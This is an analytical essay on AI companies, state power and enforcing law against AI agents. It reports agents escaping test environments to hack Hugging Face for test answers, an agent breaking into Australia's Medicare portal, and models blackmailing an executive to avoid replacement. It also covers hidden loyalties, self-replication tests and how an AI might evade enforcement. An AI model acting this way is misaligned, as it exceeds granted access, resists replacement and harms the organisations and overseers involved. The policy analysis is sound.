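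Anthropic briefly had some leverage over the US government in April 2026. It announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump had said of its technology that "we don't need it, we don't want it". Ten days later Amodei was discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials, and around the same time the press reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using the model. A few weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well as Mythos in the British government's hacking tests. When the leading companies are that close, a government can always wait for a competitor to catch up or switch to one that has. If Cotra is right about what happens when AI does the research, competitors might not catch up next time.

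The timing is also worrying. Agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, but the appeals court took more than six months to rule, and nearly two months later it hadn't decided whether to rehear the case. A lead that opened up in three months would be settled long before the courts resolved a case like this.

### When a president and a company act together

The test of independence assumes that the government wants to restrain the company. If the head of government is the company's partner, he can give it the licences, public money, land and legal protection it would otherwise worry about losing. The police who might investigate its chief executive report to ministers or officials who answer to him. In return, the company can offer surveillance that doesn't need informants and weapons that carry out orders soldiers might refuse. Rulers have usually needed large numbers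 of people for this work, but he needs the cooperation of far fewer if he can tell the company whom these systems should obey.

A government's ability to see and stop an AI company is reassuring only if the people who see what the company is doing don't also benefit from it. This is probably why most of the danger in the Forethought estimates comes from routes that involve more than a company leader.

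Anthropic's two refusals covered mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the tools a ruler planning a coup would most want. Nothing in either ruling suggests that the department wanted them for a coup, and it asked only for lawful uses. But one company's refusal is a weak safeguard when a government can turn to other suppliers. If five capable suppliers each have an independent 80% chance of refusing an improper request, the chance that at least one agrees is 67%. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every AI contract allow "any lawful use", which lets the department make the initial judgment of what is lawful.

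The power that lets the government stop a company from exploiting the army's dependence on it also lets a president with bad intentions punish a company for refusing him. Henderson's narrower reading of the law would leave companies freer to refuse, and the department could still drop any supplier it disliked by ordinary means. That seems preferable while the government has several suppliers to choose from. If only one were left, Katsas's view might be the better one.

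The courts did block Trump's order within a month, and the government appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of the injunction. But the courts could act only because Anthropic sued. A company that had agreed to the president's request would have no reason to sue, and outsiders might not know there was anything to sue over. It would then be up to employees of the company and the government to speak up, at some risk to themselves, and a company whose AI did most of the work would have fewer employees.

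Such a pair might not keep what they had taken. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* doubts that the first people to hold this kind of influence would remain in control. It suggests that an AI system pursuing its own ends would have strong reasons to take over a leading AI company, because the company would give it room to expand and a society too dependent on it to switch it off. A government can threaten a chief executive with prison, and he will usually take the threat seriously, but it has no obvious equivalent threat to use against an AI system.

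## Can the law be enforced against AI agents themselves?

The threat of prison works on people because they have bodies, limited lives and plans that prison would spoil. An AI agent has no body to lock up and normally no money to take. When one breaks the law, the state can still act against the people and machines behind it, as governments did when several companies' agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

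### Why punishment has little hold on an agent

An officer could delete the agent, but the threat of deletion deters only a system that prefers to go on existing, expects the punishment and takes it into account. Deterrence is even harder when hundreds of agents run on the same model. If the police delete one, the others learn nothing from it, because a model's dispositions normally change only when its developer retrains it.

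Some models act as if they had something to lose. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies worked as email assistants at a fictional firm. When they learned that an executive planned to replace them, many threatened to reveal his affair. So a threat may influence an AI system, but these models responded with blackmail rather than the obedience a state wants.

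Other kinds of control don't depend on what the agent wants. Nobody has to frighten a car to stop it.

| Where the state can act | What it can do | When this fails |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | Fine, sue or jail the person or company using the agent | The owner is unknown, abroad or broke |
| The developer | Demand records, order changes, forbid a release | Anyone can download and alter the model |
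| The computers | Seize them or switch them off | Copies run elsewhere |
| The training | Require agents that refuse to break the law | Nobody can check that the training worked |

### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents were active inside for about two and a half days, and Hugging Face's investigators thought they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

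The Australian case took much longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

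| Date | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI recorded the incident while reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of it | 92 |

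OpenAI took 54 days to notice and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Its email then went unread for nearly 36 hours and took nine days to reach the top of the government. Australia's home affairs minister later said that attackers now exploit a newly found weakness within about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission, in tests going back to April. Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In all these cases, the victim or the developer noticed first, not the police or a regulator.

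### What the authorities did

Australia's federal police told parliament that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and according to HeadTopics, the hack broke no current law. Hacking laws usually require intent to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the agent to do so. The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* raises the same problem about the July attack, which would plainly have been a crime if a person had done it, and asks whether testing such an agent might count as criminal recklessness.

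Parliament was more successful in getting answers. At a committee hearing in early October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and described new safeguards (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Reporting such incidents is now voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to do so (Reuters, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The committee then advised the government to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

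On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. He promised a regulator that could fine AI companies and test their models, under a law he plans to introduce in 2027. The review also asked the government to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

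In the United States, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). He asked 16 questions and wanted answers by 1 October (The News International, *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026)). At the end of September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed that the agency was investigating several AI companies.

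California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. Not all of the 80 were successful attacks. The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, it noticed within minutes that an agent had got out during a training run, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone stopped it. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab", and that it had published a technical report and notified the organisations affected.

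California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The court could count violations differently, but the order to change practices seems likely to matter more.

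These governments had no trouble reaching OpenAI, which sent an executive to answer questions in one country and will have to defend itself in court in another. But they struggled to find out what had happened. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, which describes OpenAI's replies to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages.

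AI companies can therefore hide incidents easily, much as Danish taxpayers can hide self-reported income. The Australian committee's independent experts would provide an outside check, as employers do when they report wages to the tax office.

Without them, penalties have to make confessing the better option for a company. Suppose it expects the authorities to discover one hidden incident in ten, and the penalty for a reported incident is 2. The penalty for a hidden incident then has to exceed 20 for reporting to be cheaper on average. Australia plans to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties, which would lower the penalty needed for hidden incidents.

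### A million agents and ten investigators

The authorities could spend months on these incidents because there were few of them. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 breaks a law each day and the state can investigate 10 cases a day.

| Agents in use | Cases a day | Share the state can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1% |

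This is enforcement swamping, but it doesn't reinforce itself as it did in the example of the 100 people who each weighed a fine against a gain, because agents that ignore the risk of punishment don't offend more when that risk falls. Their owners may respond to the lower risk, though. If only 1% of cases lead to a fine of 100, an owner expects to pay 1 per case, so he loses money on any safeguard that costs more than 1 for each case it prevents.

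If five companies run the million agents, each is responsible for about 200 cases a day, and the state can deal with a whole pattern of offences at once, as California did when it put more than 80 incidents into one lawsuit. If 100,000 people each run ten agents on their own computers, each owner has one case every hundred days on average, and there is no obvious person to sue first.

A developer can also reduce the number of cases by retraining the agents, which no police force can do with people. If retraining lowers the daily rate from one agent in 1,000 to one in 100,000, a million agents cause 10 cases a day, the most the state can handle. But one bad update could raise the rate for all of them just as quickly.

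The true rate of loss of control is unknown. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of test and training runs. If the 80 or so losses of control all came from at least two billion runs, the rate is at most one per 25 million runs. But this counts only the cases OpenAI found, and one case can involve hundreds of agents. Many of the runs may also have given an agent no chance to do harm. Agents working in offices, with access to email and bank accounts, would have far more chances.

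### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should address the problem before an AI agent is in use, by designing it to refuse illegal actions even when its owner orders them.

The argument for law-following AI starts from the law on people who act for others. An employee who commits a crime for her boss is guilty herself, so a boss who wants a crime committed has to find someone willing to risk prison, unless he has perfectly obedient software. Law-following AI would restore that obstacle without anyone having to punish the software. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply this argument above all to government, which they think should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any of its power.

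The proposal would also cover agents that break the law without orders. The agent researching medical spending broke into a portal, though nobody told it to. A law-following agent would instead have reported that the data wasn't public.

Some objections concern the law itself. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for people, and that some acts are harmless when one person does them but harmful when millions of agents do them at great speed. Agents might learn to manipulate financial markets in ways that rules against human manipulation don't cover. Many offences also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. An agent that works across borders needs to know which country's law to follow when, for example, the US government has approved breaking into a German server and Germany forbids it.

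*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) accepts that the law can put duties on things that aren't legal persons, but doubts that training can make obedience last. It warns of agents that obey the law during testing and stop when supervision weakens.

Rare offences are hard to rule out by testing, even if agents behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. A tester who sees no violation in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. To be equally confident that it is below one in 100,000, she needs about 300,000 trials without a violation. With a million agents, even rare offences happen daily.

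These are reasons not to rely on law-following AI alone, but it is the only one of the proposals that would prevent offences rather than respond to them. If AI agents refused 99% of illegal actions, the police would have a hundredth as many offences by agents to deal with.

### Making owners pay

Under strict liability, whoever is responsible for an agent pays for the harm it does, even if nobody was careless. The victim doesn't have to prove that the developer should have tested more, which would be hard to prove when only the developer knows what testing it did.

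Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing damage of 1,000, and a safeguard that costs 4 a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The safeguard prevents damage worth 8 a year on average, so an owner who has to pay for all the damage will buy it. If victims can trace the agent to him only one time in four, he expects to save only 2 a year and won't buy it. He also won't buy it if he owns no more than 100, because he can't lose more than he has, and the safeguard therefore saves him at most 0.8 a year.

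Courts could deal with the first problem by making the owners they do identify pay four times the damage, but that makes the second worse, since even fewer owners could pay. Compulsory insurance helps with the second problem, because an insurer that has to pay will check the owner's safeguards first. But no insurer could cover a disaster on the scale that some researchers fear from AI, so the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, while the company responsible can still pay.

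There is also a case for putting most of the liability on developers, because a developer can correct every copy of an agent at once, while a shopkeeper who rents one can't inspect its training. This doesn't work well for a model that anyone can download and change.

Australia is considering an offence of failing to prevent an AI system from breaking the law, which would be milder than strict liability. Britain has had a similar offence for bribery since 2011. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. With an offence of this kind, courts would not need to decide what the agent or the company intended. Companies would also have a reason to keep the records that investigators lacked in 2026.

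### Giving AI systems something to lose

The proposals so far treat the agent as a dangerous possession. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, suggest treating future AI systems more like companies. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that these systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

Suppose an AI system is as capable as people and has goals of its own, and that it and humans each choose between peace and attack. If both keep the peace, each gets 3, and if both attack, each gets 1. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack, although both would do better if both kept the peace. Repeating the game would normally help, because the victim of one attack could retaliate in a later round, but an attack that permanently disables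 the other side ends the game.

A promise of peace changes little, because either side can break it. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument, explains that a slight change in the balance of power could end such a peace. Trade is a sturdier basis for peace because it keeps producing benefits that both sides would lose by fighting.

Suppose either side could gain 40 by destroying the other now, and each values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. If peace is worth 1 a year, its total value is 10, so attacking is the better choice. If trade adds 5 a year, the total rises to 60, which exceeds the gain from attacking. Contracts therefore matter most in the proposal, because nobody trades for long with a partner who can take the goods and refuse to pay.

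Property would also let courts punish AI systems with fines, if those systems wanted to keep their money. An AI system whose property depended on the courts would have an interest in the courts surviving, much as the East India Company needed the charter that let it own property and sue.

The peace lasts only while people have something the AI system wants to buy. If it can copy itself easily, it can do for itself much of what it would have paid people to do. In the example, once trade adds only 2 a year, peace is worth 30, and attacking is the better choice again. An AI system with property could also spend it on computers, lawyers and security guards, which would make it harder to overpower later. If it has a thousand copies, a court has to know which one signed the contract and which one owns the money.

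Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are "not a panacea", and consider adding legal duties for AI systems. They think such duties would work only if AI systems also had the rights. That may be true of an AI system with lasting goals, but the 2026 agents were apparently trying to finish the tasks they had been given. Owning property would hardly have changed what the agent looking for Medicare data did.

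### Could an AI system hold out against a state?

Like the contractors in Haiti, an AI system would struggle to hold territory until robots could do most physical work. It could hold resources more easily, since money and computers can be hidden.

To keep a state from taking away its chips and electricity, an AI system would first need to run on computers that its developer doesn't control. It would then have to pay for them, replace them when they failed, and keep the police from finding or seizing them. The East India Company failed to hold its guns and ships against the British state. The police can't arrest an AI system, but they can cut the power to a building, and the most capable models need large amounts of specialised equipment that few buildings contain.

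The published evidence covers part of the first step. In April 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. The best models could often rent computers and copy files out of poorly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so those results probably understate what current models can do.

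None of the 2026 incidents went much further. The agents left Hugging Face within days, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent in the Medicare portal had kept access. The most worrying allegation, made by California and reported in TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, is that some agents gained administrator-level access to critical parts of OpenAI's own systems. Most of what a state can do about an agent depends on the developer being able to stop it, and an agent that controlled the developer's systems could interfere with attempts to do so.

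Detection is the other weak point. One agent went unnoticed for 54 days, apparently without any special effort to hide, and one that tried to hide might last much longer. It would still be a fugitive, much like the ransomware gangs, and nobody would think it had a right to what it had taken.

An AI system trying to evade the law would do better with human help, and it could pay or persuade people to open bank accounts, rent buildings and sign for deliveries. The state could then arrest those people, but if another government chose to protect the AI system, police would have as little power to stop it as they have to stop hackers in Russia.

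Better evidence that an AI system could resist enforcement would be a case of a model keeping itself running for months on computers nobody had given it, paying for them with money it had earned, and moving to other computers when someone tried to shut it down. No published incident comes close.

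## How can a state keep its advantage without becoming unchecked?

A government that fears hackers, armed companies and fugitive AI systems can buy better surveillance software and more autonomous weapons, and take closer control of the companies that make them. Each step helps it enforce the law, but together they could leave nobody able to refuse its demands.

The state in Port-au-Prince is already too weak to enforce its law, and people pay gangs to use the main roads. If a company or an AI system could ignore court orders, people in rich countries might face a milder version of the same problem. The opposite danger is a state so strong that soldiers, judges and taxpayers can no longer restrain it.

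### How many people governments have killed

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised his figure for the whole century to 262 million, partly because he decided to count deaths from the famine Mao's policies caused. Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) gives a range of 60 to 150 million.

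Scholars dispute these totals. Rummel combined other people's estimates, many made before the Soviet archives opened. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin, while the historian Timothy Snyder, using later research, estimated 6 to 9 million. Scholars also disagree about when a famine counts as a killing. The totals also include many people who died under foreign occupation, so the number of their own citizens whom governments killed is lower.

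Even so, the lowest total is large compared with ordinary murder. The UN crime office counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, and a century at that rate would come to about 46 million. The comparison is unfair to governments in one respect, because it omits the murders their police prevented, which nobody can count.

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the Khmer Rouge as an example of a small group with unchecked power. They killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, some by execution and many by hunger and overwork. They were poor administrators, who emptied the cities and abolished money. A government can therefore be deadly without much state capacity if its people can't resist or remove it.

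### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, two of the economists who studied Colombia's paramilitaries, discuss both dangers in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They borrow Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan, and distinguish three kinds. An absent Leviathan leaves people at the mercy of feuds, gangs or stifling customs. A despotic Leviathan keeps order but is accountable to nobody. They argue that people are free only under a shackled Leviathan, which can enforce the law but faces citizens organised well enough to restrain it. The "corridor" is the narrow range in which state and society are roughly equal in strength.

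Acemoglu and Robinson think a country can stay in the corridor only if state and society both keep growing stronger. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. According to a review published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, new problems that require collective action make both the state and democratic control over it grow. If citizens fall behind, the shackled Leviathan "can turn quickly into a despotic one", according to a passage of the book quoted in *What is Good Government, and Why Is It So Rare and Precious?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2020).

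Their main example is Europe. According to MIT News, they argue that the Frankish king Clovis brought parts of Europe to the entrance of the corridor in 511, when he combined Roman administration with the Franks' own political institutions, including assemblies. King John of England agreed to Magna Carta seven centuries later. If society needs that long to catch up with the state, the theory is little reassurance to a country whose government could buy a robot army within a decade.

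The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey makes a more basic criticism. According to the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, she admires the book's scholarship but thinks it confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones and is too enthusiastic about an ever bigger state. A country may need both a strong state and a strong society to be free, but strengthening both won't necessarily make it free. Surdea-Hernea's *Book review* (2021) similarly notes that the book treats the struggle between state and society as the explanation without specifying how it causes the result. This makes the theory hard to test, because if a country becomes a dictatorship, one can always say afterwards that its society wasn't strong enough.

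The idea is still a useful standard for judging policies on AI. When the state gains a new power, someone else's ability to inspect or refuse it should increase to match. In the past, much of that ability came from rulers' need for taxes, workers and soldiers. If AI reduces that need, laws and institutions will have to provide more of the restraint.

### Several suppliers

An army whose robots all run on one company's software could lose control of all of them through one hidden instruction. Forethought therefore recommends buying military AI from several companies, so that no single company could corrupt enough machines for a coup.

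Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its robots. With one supplier, the chance that the whole army is compromised is 5%. With five equal suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 23%, but the chance that most of the army is compromised falls to about 0.1%. Using five suppliers is worthwhile only if the other robots would resist the compromised ones.

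The benefit also disappears if all five manufacturers use the same AI model to write their software, because whoever corrupted that model could corrupt every robot. Forethought therefore wants the AI systems that design and pilot the weapons to come from different companies too.

The Pentagon already has several suppliers of general-purpose AI. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having several suppliers keeps the state from depending on one company, since it can switch if one refuses to cooperate or demands too much. But it also makes refusal a weaker check on the government, because a president who wants something improper has more companies to ask.

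### A limit on what one person can command

Forethought proposes that nobody, including a president or general, should personally direct enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. One way is to put each small group of machines under a different officer, so a general who wants to use many of them must persuade many people. Another is to require several officials to approve before large groups of machines can act together, perhaps with a court able to veto an unlawful order.

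A rule requiring officials to approve military orders could stop the army from defending the country if the officials took too long to answer. Suppose each of five officials has a 95% chance of approving a proper order in time and a 30% chance of approving an improper one.

| Approvals needed | Proper order goes through | Improper order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 95% | 30% |
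| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 98% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 77% | 0.2% |

Requiring four of the five officials to agree stops most improper orders, and the army can still act when one of them is asleep or dead. Relying on one official is worse in both respects. But most of this protection could disappear if the president appoints all five and can dismiss them at will.

Existing rules only partly check a state's use of force. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president alone can order the launch. Since a court ruling in 1994, Germany's government has needed parliament's consent to send armed forces into combat abroad. An American law of 1878 generally bars the army from enforcing the law at home, but a president can invoke exceptions. No government appears to have limited how many autonomous weapons one person may direct.

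Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could fight a domestic uprising. The rule would still allow these weapons to be used against invaders or hostile AI systems. It would preserve much of the protection that Leipzig's marchers had in 1989. But if a state needed robots to defeat a heavily armed gang, more soldiers would die under this rule.

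The weapons could also have an off-switch that doesn't depend on their AI working as intended. But an enemy who learned how to use the switch could disarm the army, and a plotter who controlled it could turn off only the units that opposed him.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

An audit for hidden loyalties checks whether a model secretly serves someone other than its rightful users. Anthropic's 2025 experiment suggested that auditors may need to inspect the model's training data. Forethought also wants auditors to see the training code and records of who changed it, since hiding a loyalty probably requires unusual code.

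Developers can also make a loyalty harder to insert. Forethought suggests giving different teams control of different stages of development, so that a plotter would need accomplices. After training, the company can compute a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model, and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. An army could then check that the model it received is the one the auditors examined. This check would not detect a loyalty inserted before the fingerprint was computed.

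To test these safeguards, Forethought proposes letting a team try to plant a loyalty in a model under realistic conditions and seeing whether the auditors catch it. This is the proposal's best feature, because without it an audit that finds nothing could mean either that the model has no planted loyalty or that the auditors can't detect one.

Audits of this kind could expose a model loyal to a chief executive or an official, so they reduce both dangers. They are weakest when one company is far ahead, which is also when they matter most. That company may know much more about hiding loyalties than anyone else knows about finding them, and the auditors may have to rely on its AI to do their work. Armies would have to require audits before they came to depend on a supplier. So far, audits for hidden objectives are mainly a research method, though developers check their own models for other kinds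 of misbehaviour.

### Evaluators inside companies

In 2026, governments learned about the break-ins by OpenAI's agents mainly from OpenAI and the victims. If evaluators worked inside AI companies, they could see such incidents as they happened and might also notice a secret project. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations at least two inspectors at each operating nuclear plant.

It matters a great deal who chooses and pays the evaluators. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). For some factories, the state assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit,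 and the factories they audited then polluted less. The gain might be smaller for AI, because a model is much harder to measure than a factory's pollution, but there is no obvious reason to expect AI companies to pick stricter auditors than factories would.

Evaluators strengthen the state against companies, but their reports also give valuable knowledge to whoever receives them. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. If the evaluators reported only to the president, he might be the first to learn which company had a model worth taking. Forethought proposes also sending the information to legislators from all the major parties, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing.

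### Models for parliaments and courts

A government that uses AI to write rules can produce more of them than its overseers can check. Suppose a ministry's AI drafts 1,000 rules a month, and a parliamentary committee has enough staff to read 50. The ministry then has little reason to fear that anyone will notice an unlawful rule. With a model as good as the ministry's, the committee could screen all 1,000 and have its staff read the 50 most suspicious. A court could similarly test whether an army's robots would obey an unlawful order.

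80,000 Hours therefore recommends sharing the most capable models with Congress and auditors when a public release would be too dangerous. More oversight doesn't directly weaken police or soldiers, so this proposal adds little to the first danger, apart from the risk that somebody steals or leaks the model.

Legislators' use of AI to oversee the executive could fail if the model favoured its maker, or the government that provided it, in ways the legislators couldn't see. A committee with models from two competing companies could compare their answers. Oversight could also fail because the executive often decides who may see secret information. Legislators and judges can buy ordinary commercial AI products, but no country is known to give them a right to use restricted models.

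### Selling what the company uses

Cotra's rule that a company must sell any model it uses internally would directly address the problem of exclusive access. Limiting sales to approved buyers, such as several government bodies, auditors and competing companies, would keep the best hacking tools off general sale.

Even then, timing would matter. Suppose again that a company's AI makes ten units of progress a month. If the company can wait three months before selling a model, its customers will always be 30 units behind. If it must sell within a week, they will be just over two units behind.

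Buyers would also get the same quality of model but could run fewer copies of it. A company could run a million while a parliament could afford a thousand. Companies would therefore also need to disclose how much computing power they use and for what purpose, as Forethought proposes.

No government has adopted the rule. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Officials could learn from these summaries that an unreleased model was dangerous, but the law would not give anyone outside the company access to it.

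### Should the public own AI companies?

Public ownership would give the public a share of a company's power. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the shares of every American company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. A public fund worth an estimated $7 trillion would hold the shares and pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is slightly more than $1,000 for every American.

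The government would also get votes and as many board seats as the other shareholders, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Sanders argues that a few rich men shouldn't decide the future of the technology without democratic say.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), arguing that the government should use the Defense Production Act to seize AI companies without compensating their owners. He calls it a question of sovereignty, which "the people must win". He also thinks AI is a weapon of mass destruction, and private ownership of such a weapon would be hard to reconcile with any state's monopoly on force.

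Senators from both parties disliked Sanders's idea. The Democrat John Fetterman said it sounded "communist" (Chalfant, 2026, *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms*). TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. But the Trump administration has also taken public stakes in companies, including the chipmaker Intel, and the president has considered government stakes in AI companies too.

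Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that people call for political control or ownership of every big new technology, always in the name of things like safety, jobs and sharing the wealth. This is a good reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is different, since AI, unlike railways, could give someone an army without soldiers.

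The more serious objection is that "the public" would have to act through the government. Under Sanders's bill, the government's directors could help a president get the surveillance tools that Anthropic refused to provide. Full nationalisation would remove the chance of a refusal. Forethought opposes merging frontier development into one project unless other risks require it. It argues that a single project would be hard to audit, would have little reason to share its best models, and would expose the whole government to any hidden loyalty or security flaw. It accepts that merging might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety and make models harder to steal.

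If a government did centralise the work, Forethought would have the legislature approve appointments to the top posts and let several companies sell access to the models. Allied governments could share the oversight.

These dangers depend on how much control comes with the shares. Norway's public investment fund, which Sanders cites with approval, never owns more than 10% of a company. A stake like that, without board seats, would share out the profits and leave power almost unchanged. An intermediate arrangement, like the one Britain made for the East India Company in 1784, could put weapons work under close public control without giving ministers a say in what the company's other models will or won't do.

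### What governments had done by December 2026

The main federal measure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its own models, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The companies also agree to stop their models from hacking into other systems.

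The accord is voluntary and doesn't name a common auditor or a method of testing, so each company can hire the auditor it prefers, as Gujarat's factories did. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows for its measures to become law later. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date.

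The federal executive has also been testing models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that in June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the leading companies met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules, but the government kept the rules private. Secrecy may keep some dangerous details from attackers, but it also prevents Congress, competitors and voters from seeing whether officials treat companies equally.

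Other measures have legal force.

| Measure | What officials can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Ask companies to keep their promises | Voluntary |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Demand safety plans and incident reports, and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Doesn't require an outside audit |
| EU AI Act | Test general-purpose models, order changes or withdrawal, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide revenue | Doesn't cover military or national security uses |

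Some U.S. states have begun to write outside checks into law. Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and California has laws on AI auditors. The European Commission has stronger powers, which took effect in August 2026. It can appoint independent experts to examine a model, and it could fine a company with $50 billion in revenue $1.5 billion, which is much harder to ignore than the penalties California is seeking from OpenAI. But the EU's rules apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a model that an American company kept to itself could escape them.

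Ackerman reports that Anthropic is promoting a federal bill that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. He takes this as a licence to kill up to 50, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product doesn't excuse harm below it. The power to block releases would still be considerable, and the bill's safety would depend on whether companies could challenge the regulators' decisions in court.

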